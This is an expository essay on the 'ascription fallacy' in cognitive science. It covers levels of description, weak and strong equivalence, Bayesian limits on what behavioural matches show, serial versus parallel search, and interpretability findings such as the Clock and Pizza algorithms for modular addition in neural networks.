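# The ascription fallacy in cognitive science: from similar behaviour to similar computation to an explanation of the human mind

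## The three claims and how they differ

Researchers commit the ascription fallacy when they observe that a machine behaves as people do, infer from this alone that it computes as people do, and then use the machine to explain the human mind. The risk has existed since cognitive scientists began building computer models of thinking in the 1950s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it pressing again because so much of their output looks like something a person would have written.

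In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people answer ten cents, though the right answer is five. Suppose a language model also answers ten cents. An observer could make three claims about this that are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that the model and the person behaved the same way. A transcript is enough to establish whether this is true. Researchers call it a *behavioural match* when a model's outputs agree with human responses on some measure, such as accuracy, the pattern of errors or the probability of each choice.

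A stronger claim is that the model computed its answer as the person did. Psychologists commonly explain the human mistake by saying that the person subtracts a dollar from $1.10, easily gets ten cents, and doesn't check that answer against the wording. For the claim to be true, the model must also do the subtraction internally and skip the check. But it may have done no arithmetic. The puzzle is all over the internet, often with the wrong answer next to it, so a model could produce "ten cents" just from having learned which words tend to follow which.

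The strongest claim is that the model explains why people get the puzzle wrong. Even a model that subtracted and skipped the check might not explain this. People may skip the check because checking takes effort. A network that uses the same amount of computation for every word saves none by skipping the check, so something else must cause it to do so. The model would then not explain the part of the human error that psychologists most want to understand.

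Two inferences connect these claims. The *first step* goes from similar behaviour to similar computation, and the *second step* goes from similar computation to an explanation of the human mechanism. Each step needs its own evidence. Calling the chain a fallacy is a criticism only of that evidence. A model that gives human answers may in fact compute as people do, but the answers alone do not establish this.

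An *artificial neural network* is a program built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by the strengths of the connections, called weights, then adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors on examples. Current *language models* are large neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples to adapt it to a particular job.

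### Where the phrase comes from

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) defines the fallacy as "conflating human-level behavioural performance with human-like computational mechanisms" and then explaining the AI's outputs with the biological or cognitive theories that explain the matching human outputs. The paper, accepted by *Minds and Machines*, critiques Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices.

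They cite Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, for the phrase. That article makes the argument but never uses the phrase. Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in sensory information to weighing values, and pair each with a stage of language-model processing. They argue that the processes differ at every stage, even when the outputs are similar. For instance, a person parses a situation, while a language model splits a string of characters into tokens.

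The wording dates back at least to a talk that Antonio Lieto, one of Da Pelo's co-authors, gave in Turin in May 2024. His slides, *Evitare la trappola comportamentista e la confusione tra sistemi human-like e human-level* (Lieto, 2024), show a human output and an AI output on either side of an equals sign. An arrow marked "ascription" represents crediting the machine with the competence behind the human output, and the slides end with a warning about the "ascription problem". Right after the diagram, Lieto cites his book *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* (Lieto, 2021), which calls for an equivalence between cognitive processes and the procedures inside AI systems. The underlying idea therefore dates back at least to 2021, possibly under another name.

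The 2026 definition, as worded, covers only cases where researchers apply a theory about people to a machine, such as the claim that a language model got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong because its intuition overrode its deliberation. Researchers can also explain in the other direction, by tracing how the network arrives at ten cents and reporting that people do the same. Da Pelo and colleagues object to this too, when they discuss attempts to explain human cognition through a model's learned internal features. Both directions depend on the first step, from similar behaviour to similar computation. Errors in the second direction are more serious for cognitive science because they can lead to a false psychology of people rather than of the machine.

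Both papers also claim more than the charge of fallacy requires. In a diagram caption, Da Pelo and colleagues assume that the human and the AI use "structurally different mechanisms". Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that language models have no causal reasoning and cannot monitor their own uncertainty. These claims about how the models work need their own support. A critic who holds only that matching answers do not establish a shared mechanism doesn't have to prove any of them.

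In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) lists six fallacies behind the proposal to replace human participants in experiments with language models. One of them, the "alignment as explanation" fallacy, is nearly equivalent to the ascription fallacy. It treats a correlation between human and model responses as proof of shared mechanisms. Despite its name, it is mostly an error in the first step, from similar behaviour to similar computation. Lin still recommends using the models as simulators and as cognitive models, provided that researchers check their findings against human data.

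### Levels of description and kinds of equivalence

We have not yet defined "computes similarly". Most cognitive scientists start from the work of the vision researcher David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description. He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the computational theory, which describes what the device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because only addition meets the conditions shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. The middle level covers representation and algorithm. A device can represent thirty-seven as 37, 100101 or XXXVII, and the choice matters because each notation makes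 some operations easy and others awkward. Roman numerals, for example, are hard to multiply. With ordinary numerals, the algorithm might add the rightmost digits first and carry. The bottom level is the hardware, such as gears, transistors or nerve cells.

In these terms, the first step uses behaviour, which bears most directly on what a system does, to draw a conclusion about the middle level. This level is the system's *algorithm*, the representations and sequence of operations that turn inputs into outputs. The second step also involves the *mechanism*, the organised parts and causal interactions that carry out the algorithm in a particular system.

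The levels also help clarify the word "competence", which the critics use freely. In *Representing Visual Information*, Marr noted that the linguist Noam Chomsky calls theories of the top level "competence" theories. In this narrow sense, ascribing a human competence to a cash register would not be a mistake, because the register and a shopper adding up the bill perform the same computation, which is appropriate for the same reasons in both cases. The ascription is a fallacy only if "competence" also includes how people carry out the computation.

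Two systems can also share an algorithm while having no parts in common. Marr pointed out that a child adding on paper, column by column from the right, may well be following the same procedure as a cash register. He also mentioned a tic-tac-toe computer, built by two engineers from Tinkertoys (a children's wooden construction set), that ran a standard unbeatable algorithm. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisability* for the fact that the same process can run in quite different materials. This answers the objection that language models cannot share an algorithm with the brain because they run on silicon rather than neurons. But many algorithms can carry out the same computation, which weakens the first step, because systems that behave alike may use different algorithms.

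The independence has limits. In the book's epilogue, Marr compared a formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina and a silicon chip, and found them alike only at the most general description of their function. He added that an algorithm depends partly on the hardware that runs it. Brains have far more connections per cell than a conventional computer has per logic gate, which suits them to doing many things in parallel. A difference in hardware is therefore weak evidence of a difference in algorithm.

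The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1968) and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) supplied the vocabulary for comparing two systems. Systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, works through an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One hypothesis is that for any input n it calculates

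(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

Another is that it calculates the same product but finishes by adding (2n − n). Both formulas give the same output for every n, such as 727 for an input of 7. But a computer following the second formula has to double n and subtract n from the result, while one following the first does not. The procedures are therefore weakly equivalent but not strongly equivalent.

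Buller defines the stronger relation precisely for two weakly equivalent procedures, P and Q, and any system that can run both. The procedures are strongly equivalent if every intermediate state S that the system passes through in running P has exactly one counterpart, f(S), in running Q, and if Q takes the system from f(S₁) to f(S₂) whenever P takes it from S₁ to S₂.

Flanagan was inclined to accept both formulas as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about what happens between input and output, so a scientist who wants to know how the computer works cannot accept both. Much of the argument over the ascription fallacy depends on who is right. If Flanagan is, matching inputs and outputs is enough for an explanation, and there is hardly any gap between similar behaviour and explanation. But the intermediate states matter to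 anyone who wants to know how people think.

Even weak equivalence is a demanding standard, because it covers every possible input and an experiment tests only a few. An investigator who stopped testing Flanagan's computer at 5 would have concluded that it returns whatever number it receives.

### Functional and structural models

Strong equivalence is all or nothing, and no working model of a human ability is likely to meet it in full. Critics of the fallacy therefore often use a looser contrast. A *functional model* reproduces what a system does. A *structural model* also reproduces constraints on how the system does it, and Lieto, in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, sums up the structural approach as "function + constraints". (The grid is Lieto's scheme for rating how closely a model resembles its target.)

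In the stock illustration, flight, aeroplanes and birds both stay up because moving air produces lift on a wing. An engineer can therefore learn something about gliding birds from a glider, though an aeroplane won't explain flapping. Donvito and Lieto (2026) overstate the difference in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* when they write that an aeroplane flies by mechanisms entirely different from a bird's, and so has no role in explaining birds.

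Analogy, their own subject, better illustrates what a constraint is. A person might understand electrons flowing through a circuit by thinking of passengers moving through subway tunnels, with a resistor corresponding to a narrow barrier. According to structure-mapping theory, a leading psychological account of analogy, people match each element on one side with at most one element on the other. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the theory, enforces this rule by filtering out matches that break it. A program that gave the same answers without using the rule would be a functional model in this respect. The rule counts as a constraint on human thinking only if the theory is right about people.

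A model can have too many constraints. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener remarked in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. A perfect replica would be as hard to understand as the original. Pylyshyn similarly argued in 1979 that a model with no restrictions is a general-purpose computer that could be programmed to do anything, while a model with every possible restriction is a whole human being. Donvito and Lieto conclude that "functional" and "structural" are the two ends of a continuum. Useful models lie between them, and a single system can be structural in one component and functional in another.

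Calling a network "neural" does not establish where it belongs on the continuum. Da Pelo and colleagues stress that the usual method of training artificial networks, which works backwards from an error to adjust every connection, differs greatly from anything known in the brain, and that attention and memory in these networks also work on different principles. They also think that structural resemblance alone is not enough, and that a plausible model of cognition needs both the right behaviour and the right constraints.

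### Scoring a match

Behavioural matches come in degrees, and comparing them takes a score. A common one is the *negative log-likelihood*. Before each human choice, the model assigns a probability to every option. The score looks up the probability that the model gave to the option the person actually took, and averages minus the logarithm of that number over all T choices:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln p(aₜ | xₜ)

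Here aₜ is the person's choice on trial t, and xₜ is all the information available to the model at that point. Some papers, including one by Da Pelo and colleagues, report the sum without dividing it by T. Lower values are better in either case.

Suppose a person chooses between two options on each trial. A model with no information about which one the person will choose gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693 on every trial, which is chance level. A model that gives the left-hand option a probability of 0.8 scores 0.223 when the person chooses left and 1.609 when the person chooses right, so confident mistakes worsen the score heavily. If the person chooses left on 80% of trials, this model's average score is 0.500.

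If the person's choices really are random, with an 80% chance of going left each time, no model can do better than 0.500 on average. Raising the prediction to 0.9 would worsen the average to about 0.545, because each right-hand choice would be penalised more heavily. The *noise ceiling* is an estimate of the best score any model could reach, given the randomness in the data. (When lower scores are better, the "ceiling" is a floor.) Brain recordings have one too, since the same picture shown twice to the same person produces two somewhat different responses. Researchers typically estimate it from repeated measurements, or from how well some people's responses predict other people's.

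A noise ceiling makes scores easier to interpret. For a person who goes left 80% of the time, the best possible score is 0.500, so a score of 0.52 is close to the ceiling, though it might look like modest progress against a chance level of 0.693. A model that reaches the ceiling assigns the right probabilities, but it could compute them by simulating the person's deliberation or by tallying past choices.

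## Why matching behaviour does not identify the algorithm

The first step, from similar behaviour to similar computation, can look like plain logic. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote it out as a formal argument to see where it goes wrong. Their subject is cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that uses neural networks as models of the brain and often judges a network by how closely its outputs or internal activity correlate with human data. From sentences in the field's papers they reconstructed this argument:

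- If a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do.
- This model correlates with human data.
- Therefore, this model does what humans do.

In this argument, "does what humans do" must cover the mechanism as well as the outputs. The argument is a *modus ponens*: if P then Q; P; therefore Q. This form is valid, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion, so any fault must lie in the premises.

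Anyone who accepts "if P then Q" must also accept that if Q is false, P is false (*modus tollens*). Guest and Martin point out that researchers don't reason this way when a model fails. Their example is adversarial images, which are pictures made to fool a network. A network may label an obvious panda a gibbon after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. It is then not doing what humans do, so by modus tollens it should not correlate with human data. Researchers never conclude this. They say that the network needs different training or an extra component, or they look for something human-like in the mistake.

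Researchers are right not to draw the conclusion, because they have already found the correlation on ordinary photographs. But if P is true and Q is false, then "if P then Q" is false, and they can no longer use it to interpret their successes either. The mistake is to apply the rule only to the models that pass.

Guest and Martin argue that the correct premise is that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. Inferring from the correlation that the model does what people do is then the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. If it rained, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since someone may have washed it. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time, but nobody could learn how the clockwork runs by opening the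 digital clock.

Even the corrected conditional has exceptions. A tired person who adds columns from the right will sometimes forget to carry, but a cash register following the same procedure won't, so their errors don't match even though they share an algorithm.

Guest and Martin's formalisation works better as a criticism of how researchers write than as a record of what they think. Guest and Martin themselves propose that nobody explicitly believes the faulty conditional about something as complex as the brain. They inferred it from phrases such as one paper's description of networks as "a suitable computational basis" for visual processing, which may have been meant in a weaker sense. They accept that a word like "may" turns the argument into a claim about probability, but warn that readers can still commit the fallacy.

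### How much a match is worth

The main reply is that scientists infer the theory that best explains the data, which philosophers call *abduction*, rather than deducing theories from data. General relativity implied that the sun should bend passing starlight by a particular angle. When astronomers reported roughly that angle in 1919, physicists became more confident in the theory, although a different theory could logically have implied the same angle. This inference also has the form of affirming the consequent, so rejecting every argument of that form would mean rejecting most of empirical science.

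Guest and Martin acknowledge that abduction has the same logical form. They still object that it works only when researchers have good explanations to choose among, and they suspect that the field doesn't have them yet.

The reply succeeds against the charge of invalid logic, but it leaves open how much a match should raise anyone's confidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work this out. Write S for "the model shares the human algorithm", D for "the model uses a different algorithm" and M for "the model matches human behaviour". Then:

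P(S | M) = P(M | S) P(S) / [P(M | S) P(S) + P(M | D) P(D)]

Suppose that before the test a researcher thinks a model has a 0.2 probability of sharing people's algorithm. The researcher expects the model to match people with probability 0.9 if it shares the algorithm and 0.6 if it doesn't. The numerator is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the other term in the denominator is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A match therefore raises the probability of a shared algorithm from 0.2 to 0.18/0.66, or about 0.27. The table repeats the calculation for two other kinds of test. All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

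| Kind of test | Chance that a different algorithm also matches | Probability of a shared algorithm after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary comparison | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Model trained to match people | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Test chosen to separate the algorithms | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The model matches people equally well in every row. The rows differ only in how easily it could have done so with a different algorithm. Training a model on human responses makes it respond more like people whatever algorithm it ends up with, so a match afterwards barely raises the probability that it uses the same algorithm as people from the starting point of 0.2. Even someone who starts at 0.5 should only move to about 0.51 after seeing the trained model match.

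The last column shows the probabilistic version of modus tollens. A researcher who becomes more confident after a match has to become less confident after a mismatch. The researcher can legitimately blame the mismatch on something other than the algorithm, such as the network's training pictures. But if poor training would often stop a model with the human algorithm from matching, then 0.9 was too high a value for P(M | S). If the value were 0.6, a match on the ordinary comparison would be no evidence that the model has the human algorithm.

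Ordinary comparisons rarely provide independent evidence of a shared algorithm. If ten of them did, they would raise its probability from 0.2 to about 0.94. But a network that matches human answers on one set of word puzzles by using word associations will probably match them on the next set in the same way, so the later matches add much less evidence than the first. The probability of a match under a different algorithm is also an average over every rival, including those that nobody has thought of, and researchers who can't imagine another way to do a task will tend to set it too low.

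Some critics go further and treat behaviour as no evidence at all. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines a rule that appears to guide several well-known sceptics of language models. Under this rule, behavioural tests are no evidence that an AI has a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as a connection between the system's words and things in the world. Rushing argues that once the rule is stated in probabilities, it absurdly implies that failing a behavioural test is evidence that the theoretical feature is present. Rushing is concerned with abilities such as deception, which a system could have without exercising them in the human way. Still, the arithmetic supports the narrower point that a match is usually at least some evidence, since it raises the probability of a shared algorithm by about a hundredth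 even for the model trained to match people.

### What a good fit leaves out

Psychologists argued over much the same problem before deep learning. *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) criticised the habit of supporting a theory by showing that its equations closely fit the data. Such theories usually have free parameters, numbers that the researcher adjusts to get the best possible fit. Suppose people slow down by 40 milliseconds when a task gets harder. A theory that allowed only a slowdown of 30 to 50 milliseconds could easily have failed this test, whereas one that its author could have adjusted to fit anything from zero to 500 milliseconds was much less likely to fail. Yet a graph of the fit would look the same for both theories.

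Roberts and Pashler concluded that readers need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, and whether the data are precise enough to rule those results out. They also asked whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory. For example, a theory might firmly imply that people get faster with practice, but nobody considered it plausible that they would get slower. Answering these questions is a way to estimate P(M | D), the chance of a match under a different algorithm, which cannot be determined from the fit alone.

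Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that a good fit is a sensible first step for a theory, but not sufficient. This is compatible with the criticism. We have reason to doubt a theory that cannot fit the data, so a good fit gives a theory some support, but it does not rule out rivals that also fit.

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than the models Roberts and Pashler had in mind. The psychologist Dominic Massaro complained in 1988, in a passage Guest and Martin quote, that a single connectionist model, as neural network models of the mind were then called, could simulate results that "imply mutually exclusive psychological processes". If a network could have reproduced either of two opposite findings, its success with the observed one is little evidence of how people produced it.

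Researchers now usually test a network on data they held back from training. This guards against a network that has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

### Serial and parallel processes with identical timings

In one well-studied case, a short mathematical proof shows that matching behaviour is no evidence of a matching algorithm. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. The average response time rose in a straight line, by about 40 milliseconds for each extra digit in memory. Sternberg concluded that people search their memory *serially*, comparing the new digit with one remembered digit at a time.

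The obvious alternative was a *parallel* search, in which all the comparisons start together. Sternberg ruled out a large class of parallel searches, in which each comparison runs at the same speed however many others are running. In such a search, a person who has to wait for the slowest comparison takes longer as the number of comparisons grows, but by less each time. If the comparison times are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 milliseconds, the expected waits for one to four comparisons are 100, 150, 183 and 208 milliseconds.

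This left out the possibility that parallel comparisons might share a limited capacity, so that each one slows down when there are more of them. Townsend and others showed around 1970 that such a process can produce the same straight line as a serial search, as Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. A case with two items, A and B, is small enough to check by hand.

In the parallel process, work on both items starts at the same time. A finishes at a rate of 3 per second and B at a rate of 1 per second. A rate of 3 means that an unfinished item has a probability of 3 dt of finishing in any tiny interval dt, however long it has been running. As soon as one item finishes, all its capacity passes to the other, which then runs at a rate of 4.

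The serial process works on one item at a time, always at a rate of 4. It processes A first with probability 0.75 and B first otherwise.

For the parallel process to finish A first at time t, A must finish at that moment, which has a probability density of 3e^(−3t), and B must still be running, which has a probability of e^(−t). Multiplying them gives

3e^(−3t) × e^(−t) = 3e^(−4t).

For the serial process to finish A first at time t, it must have started with A and then taken exactly t:

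0.75 × 4e^(−4t) = 3e^(−4t).

The densities for finishing B first are e^(−t) × e^(−3t) and 0.25 × 4e^(−4t), both of which equal e^(−4t). Whichever item finishes first, the other takes a further time s with density 4e^(−4s) in both processes, regardless of t. The two processes therefore produce the same orders and times with exactly the same probabilities, so no number of trials could tell them apart. On average, both take a quarter of a second to finish the first item and half a second to finish the pair.

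The same argument applies to longer lists. If a parallel search processes a total of 25 digits per second and always redistributes that capacity among the unfinished digits, it completes one every 40 milliseconds on average. The average total search time therefore grows by 40 milliseconds per digit, which is Sternberg's slope.

The processes still do different things. A tenth of a second after the start, the parallel one has been working on both items and the serial one on only one. Townsend insists that equivalent mathematics for a particular experiment doesn't mean that a parallel machine "made out of wires, gears or neurons" operates in real time as a serial one does. He also rejects the suggestion that psychologists might as well call the search serial by convention when they cannot tell the difference, because people soon forget that it was a convention and "the 'as if serial' becomes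 'the serial.'"

### Tests that can separate them

Townsend's paper is mostly about better experiments, including one that controls how long people see each item. Suppose five items appear together for 200 milliseconds on some trials, and one after another for 200 milliseconds each on others. When the items appear together, a serial process has only about 40 milliseconds for each, so people should make more mistakes on those trials. A parallel process with enough capacity has the full 200 milliseconds for every item on both kinds of trial. Charles Eriksen and Terry Spencer in 1969, and Richard Shiffrin and Gerald Gardner in 1972, made such comparisons and found support for parallel processing.

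A drop in accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because parallel processing with a fixed capacity could also produce one. If five items share that capacity equally for 200 milliseconds, each gets a fifth of it, which may be no better than getting all of it for 40 milliseconds. Townsend therefore treats such a drop as weaker evidence for serial processing than equal accuracy is for parallel processing.

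Another method slows the processing of each item separately. Suppose a person must process two items before answering, each item takes 200 milliseconds, and blurring an item adds 100. A serial process takes 400 milliseconds with no blur, 500 with one item blurred and 600 with both, so each blur adds the same amount. A parallel process takes 200 milliseconds with no blur and 300 with either one or both items blurred, because the delays overlap. If processing times vary from trial to trial, the second blur also slows a parallel process, but by less than it would alone. Researchers can use this method without changing the number of items, so they avoid the confusion between serial processing and limited capacity that undermined the straight-line argument.

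The method assumes that each blur affects the processing of only one item. The capacity-sharing process in the worked example could break this assumption, because anything that slows A also delays when B receives A's capacity.

Townsend also describes ways to detect partly processed items. An interrupted serial process should leave at most one such item, while a parallel process can leave several, so people might confuse several letters with similar-looking ones on the same trial. In a small pilot experiment, Townsend and a colleague tried a related technique, asking for a second response to each item. The results were compatible with the loosest version of the serial hypothesis but hard to reconcile with the stricter ones.

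None of this has produced a single answer for the whole mind. In one group of pattern-matching experiments, people seemed to process simple patterns in parallel and complicated ones serially. Townsend warns that in psychology a small change in circumstances often alters the result, so even a good test may establish the algorithm only for the task tested.

### Anderson's argument about representations

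The psychologist John Anderson made a much more general case in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Psychologists were then debating whether mental images are stored in a picture-like form or as sentence-like descriptions. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found in 1971 that the time people take to judge whether two drawings show the same object rises in a straight line with the angle by which one is rotated relative to the other. Turning a mental picture at a steady speed would produce this pattern, but so could a system that stored only descriptions, if it updated the described angle in small, equal steps.

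Anderson's point was that an experiment never tests a representation alone. It tests a pair, consisting of a representation and the processes that use it, and a change to one can compensate for a change to the other. Suppose that a model encodes a stimulus x as E(x), transforms it with an operation T and turns the result into a response with R, so that its behaviour is R(T(E(x))). Now choose a different format, with a function f that translates each state in the old format into exactly one state in the new. Define

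E′(x) = f(E(x)), T′(y) = f(T(f⁻¹(y))), R′(y) = R(f⁻¹(y)).

In R′(T′(E′(x))), each f⁻¹ cancels an f, leaving R(T(E(x))), so the new model gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. Similarly, a calculator could store its numbers as Roman numerals, convert them to ordinary digits to multiply, and convert the answer back.

The construction guarantees the same responses but not the same response times. Critics, including Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1979, objected that it proves less than it appears to. The Roman-numeral calculator actually multiplies with ordinary digits, and its conversions take extra work. If every step of the new process corresponds to exactly one step of the old, the two satisfy Buller's definition of strong equivalence, and it is debatable whether they differ in anything but notation. Any additional steps would take time, so a researcher would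 have some chance of detecting them. A defender of Anderson can still suppose that the conversions are too fast to notice, but that extra assumption about the system needs its own evidence.

Anderson thought that behaviour alone could not show whether mental images are pictures or descriptions, but that physiological evidence might. In 1999, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues looked for such evidence. They found activity in an early visual area of the brain while people visualised striped patterns, and magnetic pulses to that area slowed people's judgments about the patterns. This suggests that the area takes part in imagery. Pylyshyn replied to research of this kind that activity in a visual area doesn't show that the information there has the form of a picture. Brain data narrow the range of possible algorithms, but researchers have to interpret them, just as they do behavioural data.

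### Block's lookup table

Ned Block described an extreme rival algorithm in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing and store them all in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. Block judged the machine to have the intelligence of a toaster, even though it could pass for an intelligent person for the full hour.

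Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly. His machine is also the extreme case for the first step, the inference from similar behaviour to similar computation. For an hour, it can respond as well as a person on any topic, but it only searches a list to find each response.

The usual reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose that an hour's conversation contains 5,000 words and that, on average, only two words could sensibly come next at any point. There would be 2^5000 possible conversations, a number with more than 1,500 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Block knew the machine was unrealistic, but his argument was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be possible in principle. Someone who wants to know how an actual network works can ignore machines that could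 not be built. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that limits on a program's size and running time affect what we can infer from its behaviour.

In terms of Bayes' rule, these limits rule out some of the rivals that make up D, and their probability passes to the others. How many they rule out depends on the test. A large network could easily store a table of sums for every pair of three-digit numbers, which needs fewer than a million entries. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need nearly 10^20 entries, far more than the number of weights in any language model. A model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers it has never seen must therefore be using some compact procedure, but not necessarily the one a child uses on paper.

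## Networks that reach the same answers by different algorithms

Researchers can read and change any number inside a trained network, which nobody can do with a person. For a few simple tasks, this has let them work out which algorithm a network uses. The clearest cases come from *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock face, where eight o'clock plus six hours is two o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, because it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get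 nearly all the unseen pairs right too, a delayed improvement called *grokking*. Its accuracy on the training pairs was perfect before and after this improvement, although it had changed from recalling answers to calculating them.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The calculation that Nanda and colleagues found is now known as the Clock. On an ordinary twelve-hour dial, it would add 8 and 6 like this:

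1. Place each number on a circle, with 30° for each hour. The 8 goes at 240° and the 6 at 180°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°.
3. Read off the number at 60°, which is 2.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds two angles by multiplying these numbers together:

cos(240° + 180°) = cos 240° cos 180° − sin 240° sin 180° = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

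The matching formula for the sine gives 0.87, and the angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to 60°.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would be only about 3° apart and get almost the same score. The network therefore used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that only the right answer scored highly on all five. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five patterns from the network, its performance fell to chance. Deleting all the other patterns of this kind slightly improved performance.

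In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different algorithm, the Pizza, in similar networks trained to add and wrap round at 59. The Pizza also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then it finds the midpoint between them, inside the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°. All pairs that add up to 2 on this dial have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre, running from 30° to 210°. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, as if it were finding a slice of pizza. It does this by roughly doubling the midpoint's angle, and twice 210° is again 420°, or 60°.

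Unlike the Clock, the Pizza works less well the further apart the two numbers are on the circle, because their midpoint is closer to the centre, where all the lines meet. The table gives the score that each algorithm, using a single circle, would assign to the right answer for four sums that all come to 2.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 + 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
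| 9 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The Pizza cannot compute 10 + 4, because these numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues' networks largely avoided this problem because no two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. A Pizza network can therefore be just as accurate as a Clock network.

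### Telling the two apart

The table suggests a test that needs only the networks' outputs. In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, the score for the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, but in another it hardly depended on this distance. On a scale from 0 (the distance accounts for all the variation in that score) to 1 (it accounts for none), the first network came out at 0.17 and the second at 0.85.

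Another test measured how the scores responded to small changes in the stored positions of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two positions, so changing either one should have the same effect, whereas the Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the effects of changing each position was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

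Removing all but one circle from the Pizza network lowered its accuracy to 33%, and the network failed completely on pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles its accuracy recovered to 91%, while the Clock network with three circles was still perfect.

So behaviour did help identify the algorithm once the researchers looked at graded scores rather than accuracy. But they needed to know both algorithms to see what to look for, and even then a good fit could have misled them. For each circle they isolated in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, but the incorrect Clock formula still accounted for about 75%, which might have satisfied someone who had thought only of the Clock.

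Which algorithm a network learned depended on the strength of its *attention*, the component of a transformer that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. Attention makes multiplication easy. Networks with full-strength attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with weak attention the Pizza. Many learned neither, and only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how most of these did the sums.

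Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms depends on how finely one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In both types of network, each group of neurons responds to numbers at regular intervals, such as roughly every fourth number, and several groups together identify the answer.

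By Buller's definition, however, the Clock and Pizza algorithms are not strongly equivalent. The Clock reaches the same point for 7 + 7 as for 8 + 6, while the Pizza reaches two different points on the same line, so their intermediate states do not correspond one to one. Anyone who claims that a model computes as people do has to say how detailed the comparison is.

### Addition in language models

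Language models learned to add from text, without being trained specifically to do it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers below 100. The models got between 77% and 98% of the answers right.

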